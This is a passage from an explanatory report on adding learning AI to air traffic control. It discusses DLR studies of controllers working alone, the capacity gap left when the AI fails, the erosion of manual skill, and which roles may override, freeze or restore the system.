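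In the same concept, one human controller works with the digital one. European sectors usually have two people, one who instructs pilots and another who plans and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. DLR wants to combine these jobs because air traffic providers are short of staff. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) tested an intermediate step in which one controller had six support tools but no digital partner. One tool highlighted urgent situations that the controller had not yet looked at.

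At 80 per cent of the sector's maximum declared capacity, Hunger and colleagues found no harm to safety or efficiency compared with a team of two. They estimate that the arrangement could make air traffic control 40 per cent more cost-efficient. But they simulated only normal conditions and assumed that every aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link. They recommend testing abnormal conditions next.

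A single controller may also have less attention to spare than her own ratings suggest. In *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, Hunger and Materne (2025) compared twelve controllers working alone and in pairs, at two traffic levels described in the paper as above 80 per cent of the maximum. The controllers rated their workload about the same in both arrangements, but they took significantly longer to respond to the rating prompt when they worked alone. Hunger and Materne conclude that working alone does not raise workload critically. That may be true in normal traffic, but the slower responses suggest that a controller working alone might also be slow to take over from a failed system.

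### Who takes the other four aircraft

Suppose people alone can safely handle 16 aircraft in a sector, and people and AI together can handle 20, the 25 per cent gain that DLR reports. The fallback capacity is then 16. If the AI fails with 20 aircraft in the sector, the extra four remain the controller's responsibility until they leave the sector or another controller accepts them.

The supervisor can ask neighbouring sectors to stop sending traffic. If an aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector, one of the 20 leaves every 36 seconds on average. With no new arrivals, the number falls to 16 in about two and a half minutes. If the neighbours can only halve the flow, it takes about five minutes. During that time the controller has more aircraft than she can safely handle, some of which the AI had been guiding. The neighbouring controllers also have to delay or reroute traffic that was about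 to leave their sectors. If the same fault has disabled their AI, they may have too many aircraft themselves.

A second controller could take over part of the sector, but only if one is available immediately. The provider could also keep traffic at 16, which would remove the danger but also most of the benefit. A reasonable compromise would be to allow 20 only when a second controller is on standby or the neighbouring sectors have confirmed that they can hold traffic back. The provider has to make either arrangement before the AI fails.

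The gap could also be larger than four. A sector's declared maximum normally assumes two controllers, while DIRC is meant to work with one. If 16 is the maximum for two controllers, the 80 per cent of maximum that Hunger and colleagues tested with one is about 13 aircraft. A sector with 20 aircraft would then have seven too many. One controller might manage more than 13, since the researchers did not look for her limit, but she might manage fewer after a sudden failure. The sector would need a second controller in that situation, and much of the promised saving comes from not having one.

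Gerdes and colleagues planned for partial failures. If the digital controller can no longer send instructions by data link, for example, the human controller sends them by radio. If it can no longer solve conflicts automatically, she moves a point on the aircraft's path until the display shows that the path is clear. These substitutes are sensible when a single function fails, but each gives her more to do. For larger failures, they propose returning to one controller with support tools, "or at least" to the first stage of their plan. The first stage has two controllers, so that option requires a second person to be available.

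The operator can display the digital controller's list of planned instructions, which would help her take over the aircraft it is controlling. If the digital controller is faulty, the list may be wrong or unavailable, so a copy on a separate system would be safer.

Fallback capacity can also change over time. If updates raise the joint capacity from 20 to 24 aircraft while lack of practice lowers the human capacity from 16 to 14, the gap grows from four aircraft to ten. A provider that monitored only the joint capacity would see an improvement and miss the growing gap.

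### Fading manual skill

The main problems controllers reported in Hendrikse's survey included complacency, over-reliance on automation and declining manual skills. Automation failures also increased their workload. She warns that controllers may no longer have the experience to work without the system when it fails and they have the most to do. Most of them also used workarounds because their automated systems did not work properly together, and she reports that some of these led to incidents such as reduced separation between aircraft.

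The survey is useful because it covers working controllers in several countries, but it records what they think about their skills, not how well they perform. Hendrikse's article doesn't give the number of respondents, and it describes automation in general, most of which doesn't learn. She began her research after reports of accidents and incidents in South Africa rose, but most of the figures she cites concern general aviation (mainly private and other non-airline flying), and many things besides air traffic control automation affect those figures.

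Bainbridge's argument that monitoring erodes skill also motivated an earlier DLR-led project. The project planned to test automation that changes how tasks are divided to keep people involved, but the CORDIS description gives its aims and no results. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a controller's fallback capacity falls when she works with AI every day.

Neogi and colleagues give a reason to preserve broad skill as well as the ability to follow emergency procedures. They cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. These crews had to work out a response from their general knowledge of the aircraft. A system that learns in operation could fail in ways that no procedure covers,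 so its operators may need this ability more often.

Neogi and colleagues also question the common belief that people are bad at monitoring. They note that the 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and others, which many researchers cite for this belief, called people poor *passive* monitors. On this view, a controller who still handles some of the aircraft herself should be better prepared to take over than one who only watches.

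Controllers in the arrival-sequencing study proposed working regularly without the AI. This would reduce a sector's average capacity only slightly. If a controller works one shift in ten without the AI, handling 16 aircraft instead of 20, average capacity falls by 2 per cent, from 20 to 19.6. Nobody has established that one shift in ten is enough, so the provider would have to adjust the interval if the number of aircraft she could handle without the AI kept falling. These shifts would also not prepare her for losing the AI with 20 aircraft already in the sector, which she can practise safely only in a simulator.

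### Who may override, freeze or restore the system

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs as they appear. People in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. People in the compliance layer make sure the organisation follows the rules. In air traffic control, controllers and supervisors do the real-time work, while experienced controllers, engineers and developers do the systemic work.

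Their example does not specify who may stop a system from learning or restore an earlier version. The table's right-hand column shows one way a provider could add those duties.

| Role | Duties in Gaube and colleagues' example | Suggested additions for a system that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Accept, adjust or override advice, switch off a faulty function, and report problems | Mark odd advice and ask the supervisor to freeze learning |
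| Supervisor | Watch several sectors, move work between them, and decide whether a system stays on | Freeze learning immediately and reduce traffic to the fallback capacity |
| Engineering staff and developers | Find the causes of problems, replay incidents, and retrain models | Monitor error rates centrally, save earlier versions, and prepare one for use |
| Provider's management and compliance staff | Set procedures, audit the system, and suspend it if necessary | Authorise a restored version, decide when learning may restart, and measure fallback capacity |

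Overriding one suggestion affects one or two aircraft, so the controller should never need permission to do it. Switching the whole system off affects how much traffic the sector can take. The supervisor should decide this when there is time, because she can also arrange for fewer aircraft or more staff. If there isn't time, the controller has to be able to switch it off herself. Weak fallback arrangements can make the controller hesitate to do this, for example if she knows she will be left with four more aircraft than she can handle.

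Freezing the system's learning is a milder step than switching the system off. A frozen system keeps working but stops changing, so there is no loss of capacity and what the controller knows about it stays true. A supervisor should therefore be able to freeze it at any hour without first finding an engineer. If nothing was wrong, the provider loses only a few hours of learning.

If the system has already learned something harmful, however, it will keep doing it after being frozen, and the controller will still have to override it or switch it off. In an aircraft, freezing at the wrong moment could be dangerous. If Michael Adams had been able to freeze the X-15's control system after his spin, its gain would have stayed at the maximum, when he needed to disengage the system.

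Restoring an earlier version is risky because it is another change. The earlier version may contain a fault that engineers have since fixed, or it may not suit new routes. Controllers who joined after it was replaced will never have worked with it. Gaube and colleagues note that most air traffic organisations test a changed system in simulation for several weeks, without an incident, before they use it. A system that learns in operation bypasses that step every day, so an automatically saved copy may be as untested as the version it would replace. The provider should keep at least one version that it has fully tested and briefed its controllers on. Engineers can prepare that version, but a manager should authorise its use, preferably from the start of a shift. Somebody would have to retest it if the airspace had changed, as with the Bluebird agents.

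The person who froze the learning should not restart it alone. The engineers should first explain what went wrong, and the provider should check that the explanation fits what controllers reported. This internal check matters more because outside checks may be weak. According to Hendrikse, no explicit international standard requires national regulators to certify automated air traffic control systems.

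Gaube and colleagues list controllers' heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as ways that oversight can fail. When responsibilities are unclear, the controller and supervisor may each assume that the other has reported a problem. Neogi and colleagues describe a related difficulty that arises when a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the result. That person has the extra task of monitoring the machine. When a provider lets a system do more, it should count this monitoring as part of the controller's workload.

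An airline crew has no supervisor beside them and can't wait for an engineer, so the pilots need to be able to freeze or disengage a learning system themselves. Maintenance staff on the ground should handle any restoration. If the pilots freeze the system during a flight, the next crew may receive an aircraft that behaves differently from the rest of the fleet. The aircraft's technical log should include how the aircraft now behaves, as well as what the first crew switched off.
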